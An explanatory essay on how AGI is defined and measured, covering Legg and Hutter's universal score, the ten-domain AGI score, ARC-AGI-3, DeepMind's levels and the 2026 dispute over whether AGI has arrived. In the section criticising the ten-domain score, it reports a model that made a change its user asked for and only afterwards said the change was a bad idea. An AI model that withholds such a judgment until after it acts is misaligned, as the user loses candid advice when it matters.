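The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, or technically on the *reference machine* that runs it. A toy example with two environments shows why this matters. The calculator earns a reward of 1 in arithmetic and 0 in naming animals, and the child earns 0.1 and 0.9.

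| | Program for arithmetic | Program for naming | Calculator's score | Child's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 5 bits | 3 bits | 0.031 | 0.116 |
| Second language | 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.125 | 0.041 |

The child wins in the first language and the calculator in the second.

In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, however foolish, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They choose a language in which a very short program produces an environment that rewards exactly the moves this agent makes and gives no further reward after any other move. Because its program is so short, that environment gets nearly all the weight in the score.

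They also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, because for each agent there is an environment that favours exactly its behaviour. Dominance therefore cannot be used to rank agents if the list includes every possible task.

Even sensible languages can differ by 20 bits in how briefly they describe an environment, which changes its weight by a factor of about a million. Ruling out perverse languages therefore would not settle the weights, and there is no agreed test of which language is the natural one. Genewein and colleagues mention the option of counting only tasks of current or future human interest. That would exclude the strangest environments, but people would have to agree on what interests them.

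### A score for each domain

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of their mental abilities. Its score covers ten domains adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list of human abilities. Each domain is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
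|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero on storing new memories. They couldn't, for instance, recall a film that a user had shown them the weekend before. They lost four of the ten points for retrieval because they often made up facts. GPT-5 read, wrote and did simple sums quickly, but the marks for speed were low because several of the speed tests involve pictures or sound, which it handled slowly.

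GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. Merging those three subjects into one domain and weighting the resulting eight domains equally would lower its score from 57% to 47%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that psychologists settled the list of abilities long ago, but whoever applies it to AI still chooses the tests, the weights and how to add up the scores.

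Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights would be reasonable, and they warn against relying on the total score. An AI that scored 90% overall but zero on storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. They also warn that developers can use a model's strength to hide a weakness, for instance by giving the model a very long text to read because it can't remember last week's work.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% on their AGI measure was unlikely within a year. Khoja, who co-wrote their paper, and Hiscott expected most of the remaining progress to come from ordinary research and engineering (*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, 2025). In August 2026 the measure's project page still had no scores for models after GPT-5, so nobody can tell from this measure how much of the gap remains.

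A harder criticism is that a system could pass every test and still lack something. *A bad definition of AGI* gives the example of a model that made a change its user had asked for. When the user then asked whether the change had been a good idea, the model answered, in effect, "absolutely not". The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives you the haircut you asked for, then tells you it looks awful. A sensible hairdresser would have said so first, and it isn't obvious which of the ten domains would cover that.

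### Excellent in eight domains or decent in ten

If system A scores 100 in eight of the ten domains and 0 in the other two, while system B scores 70 in all ten, neither system is better than the other in every domain.

| Way of combining the scores | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 80 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 70 |
| Minimum | 0 | 70 |

A scores higher on the average, and B scores higher on the minimum and the geometric mean. The minimum depends only on the weakest domain, so improving the other nine doesn't change it. The geometric mean also falls to zero if any score does, but scores that are low without being zero pull it down far less than they do the minimum. A would overtake B on the geometric mean with only 17 in each of its two weak domains, but it would need more than 70 in both to overtake B on the minimum.

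Other methods fall in between. One averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, which gives A 64 and B 70. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also replaces the plain average of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains with a measure that penalises unevenness. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0 for storing memories, which makes their geometric means 0. The geometric mean would therefore have shown no progress between them, which can't be right either.

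Whether B has the more general intelligence and would be more useful depends on what the scores mean and how many domains a typical job involves. Suppose a score is the chance of getting one part of a job right, and each part draws on a different domain, chosen at random.

| Domains a job needs | A finishes the job | B finishes the job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 47% | 34% |
| 6 | 13% | 12% |
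| 7 | 7% | 8% |
| 10 | 0% | 3% |

On this reading, A is the better worker unless a job needs at least seven domains, because B's errors add up too. But if a score of 70 means that B can reliably do anything up to a certain difficulty, B can finish any job below that level, while A can't finish any job that involves its two blind spots. Neither the average nor the minimum is correct for every purpose.

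### Levels and profiles

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI by how many people it outperforms. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* lists the levels above "No AI" as emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. An emerging AGI is roughly comparable to an unskilled person. Competent, expert and virtuoso AGIs outperform 50%, 90% and 99% of skilled adults, respectively, across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a superhuman one outperforms everybody. "Skilled" means having the skill being tested, so an AI translating Finnish is compared with people who know Finnish, not with the average adult, who would score close to zero.

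The scheme has only two categories for breadth, narrow and general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). A calculator is clearly narrow, but a model that can do everything except learn from what happened last week is hard to place in either category.

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, give up the single grade. They divide the mind into ten faculties:

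- perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning;
- problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others.

For each of ten faculties, testers would give the AI and a large sample of people the same private tasks, then report what percentage of the people the AI beat. The sample would represent adults who have finished secondary school. The result would be a profile of ten percentages. Burnell and colleagues show only imaginary profiles, because good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition.

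Scoring a machine by the percentage of people it beats makes it possible to compare results measured in different units, such as sums per hour and marks out of 100. But this percentage can't show how far ahead a machine is once it beats everyone. ENIAC and an H100 chip would both get 100% for arithmetic, though the H100 is billions of times as fast.

A system above the median in all ten faculties would be unusually well rounded, though it may sound no better than an ordinary person. If people's scores in the ten faculties follow a normal distribution and each pair correlates at 0.5, only one person in 11 is above the median in all ten. Only about one in 100,000 would be in the top 1% in all ten, which is Burnell and colleagues' highest standard.

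### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is also a weighted index. Its weights come from what people pay for, and wages already exist for thousands of jobs, so nobody has to judge whether planning matters more than memory.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that the definition puts economic productivity above things such as care and ethical judgement. In Information Age's article *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, she says that what counts as valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. A nanny, for example, is paid for the same childcare that a parent does unpaid at home.

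When machines get good at something, its price can also fall, which reduces their share of economically valuable work. In an imaginary economy, people spend $60 on calculation and $40 on childcare, so a machine that can only calculate does 60% of the valuable work. If it makes calculation 90% cheaper and people buy the same amount, they spend $6 on it, and the machine's share falls to 6/46, or 13%, even though the machine is no worse at calculating. Something like this happened to the work human computers did in the 1940s, which is now almost free.

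OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered an even simpler test, whether an AI could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a product can earn billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone has.

### How fast a system learns

In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet argued that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can buy it with enough training data. A system's intelligence should instead be how efficiently it acquires new skills. His formula is, in outline, an average over tasks of

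skill reached × how different the task is from earlier ones ÷ (built-in knowledge + practice).

A person who plays decent chess after 1,000 games therefore does better on this measure than a program that needs a million games to reach the same level. The measure is still a weighted index, because Chollet's full formula weights each task by how much people value it.

Chollet also co-founded ARC Prize, a non-profit that defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its test ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. About 500 members of the public played them first. The human standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, which leaves out the people who failed.

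OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it saved, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In the second set-up, it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on the benchmark for longer.

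Counting actions leaves out what Astra learned before the first move, which Chollet's formula would include. ARC Prize tries to limit this advantage by building the games only from basic concepts that nearly everyone knows. But people also bring years of experience, and nobody has a good way to compare that with training on trillions of tokens of text. A system can also use few actions and still be expensive. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus a bonus for finishing.

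Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can acquire useful skills that people lack. They think definitions based on learning are easier to test than definitions based on performance, because testers can measure how fast a system learns a new task. They criticise OpenAI's definition because the list of jobs to check keeps growing.

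Their own definition has much the same problem, because the list of important things also keeps growing and people disagree about what belongs on it. Learning speed doesn't restore a single ranking either. If one system learns languages faster and another learns games faster, neither ranks higher overall until someone again chooses how to weight the two.

### Which humans

OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", to which Rebecca Johnson responded, "Which humans?" Whether an AI surpasses humans can depend as much on which people it is compared with as on which tasks are chosen.

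*The median person.* Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system that is about as good as the median human at most mental tasks. This is a very low standard for specialist skills. Most people can't write software or read Finnish at all, so even a poor program beats them. But the median person is excellent at everyday skills, such as following a conversation in a noisy room.

Good's definition requires a machine to beat the best person at each activity. No one has ever had all of those people's abilities, and someone who did would beat every real person at almost everything. A machine could therefore be far more capable than any individual and still not meet the definition.

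Surpassing humans could mean surpassing a person with tools. Magnus Carlsen with Stockfish on his laptop plays at least as well as Stockfish, so a chess program that is far better than Carlsen may be no better than Carlsen with a computer. Whether to count tools is also a question when testing machines. In one ARC-AGI-3 set-up, Astra could write and run its own code, which the human players couldn't do, and ARC Prize cautions that those results reflect the model and its tools together. Burnell and colleagues would test an AI with its built-in tools, but admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

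Genewein and colleagues set the highest of these standards for superintelligence. On virtually every task, the system must reliably outperform a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who work on that one task for ten years. For 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of work. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and use it to do the task. The AI may also be a group, since it could consist of millions of copies.

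Nobody will ever run that experiment, but old unsolved problems are a rough substitute. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years when Alpöge and Claude proved it. This doesn't clearly meet the standard even on a single task, because those mathematicians never worked as one group of thousands and Alpöge guided Claude for months. Still, AI seems likely to meet the standard in mathematics long before it does on virtually every task.

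Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which an AI is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference. They rejected it, partly because people using AI might keep improving its results well past their own standard.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

Systems of late 2026 meet some of these definitions but not others:

| Definition | Do current systems meet it? |
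|---|---|
| Good: far better than anyone at every intellectual activity | No |
| Bostrom: far better than people in virtually all domains | No |
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all computable tasks | It has no threshold, and nobody can calculate the score |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% across ten domains | Probably not, though the last published score is for GPT-5 |
| DeepMind's "emerging AGI" | Yes, since 2023 |
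| DeepMind's "competent AGI" | Disputed |
| OpenAI's charter: better at most economically valuable work | Probably not |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | On its own games, but not shown for skills in general |
| Genewein and colleagues: better than tens of thousands of experts | No |

AI cannot meet I. J. Good's or Bostrom's standard while it still fails at many tasks that skilled people can do. It probably doesn't meet the standard in OpenAI's charter either, because a lot of paid work is physical and because, in October 2026, OpenAI's own agents finished fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, unless someone helped the agents.

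The best-known argument that AGI is already here is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment that Chen, Belkin and colleagues published in Nature in February 2026, before most of that year's advances. It argues that language models have general intelligence by any standard we would apply to a person. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises the evidence as three levels. The first is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 Turing test people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary science, which Chen and colleagues don't require because hardly any people achieve it either.

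They argue largely by rejecting requirements that people don't meet either. They say that making things up doesn't disqualify models, because people have false memories, and that models needn't be able to do everything, because no individual can. They also argue that models don't need bodies, since Stephen Hawking did physics almost entirely through text and a speech synthesiser.

This argument is persuasive against anyone who demands perfection, but less so if the requirements are taken together. Someone with a poor memory, someone who can't do mathematics and someone who is paralysed are each still generally intelligent, but it doesn't follow that a system with all their weaknesses at once would be too. Hawking, though paralysed, could learn new physics and remember it the next day, which the models of early 2026 could do only with the help of notes.

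In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in new situations, which benchmarks don't establish. They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In the 1960s, pigeons learned to tell whether photographs had people in them, even photographs they had never seen, but nobody takes this as proof of abstract thought.

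Their main example is a study of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. They often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models still gave confident answers. This is a weakness, but it is a difference in behaviour, so a better test could detect it without examining how the model works inside. The three critics also cite Legg and Hutter's definition as part of the original standard, and that definition measures only what an agent achieves.

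Later events have weakened some of their other evidence. They played down AI's mathematics as quick recombination of known techniques on isolated, sometimes obscure problems, but by November AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Their complaint about reliability has held up better. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes at an 80% success rate.

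Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, objects on different grounds. Vannacci argues that there is no need to credit language models with intelligence, because engineers know that they work by predicting tokens, and this already explains what they do. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. But by that rule, no machine that people fully understood could be intelligent, and people themselves might stop qualifying if neuroscience explained the brain.

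*Turing cycles* (2026) makes a more basic objection to the question Chen and colleagues ask, because they move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. Someone can accept that a model is intelligent across many subjects and still deny that it meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, or any other particular definition.

The argument started again in September with GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was reasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. It adds that a more capable internal model, not Astra, produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, so one shouldn't credit Astra with everything OpenAI's systems can do.

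Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right. Such a failure would show that Astra doesn't match an eight-year-old at every task, but it would barely change its average score over many tasks. Brockman was impressed by Astra's speed and skill at using a computer, while Walsh was looking for gaps, so they could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

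Critics can also change definitions. Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* answers that Marcus had helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but then judged Astra by a different list of ten tasks, some of which sound more like superintelligence. Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed that list before Astra existed, counting eight successes out of ten as strong evidence of generality, but it sets a higher standard than matching a well-educated adult.

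A lot of money once depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a claim that a panel of experts would have had to verify, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Huxiu reports that the companies have since replaced that condition with a fixed term. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was officially announcing AGI, he said the word no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft contract.
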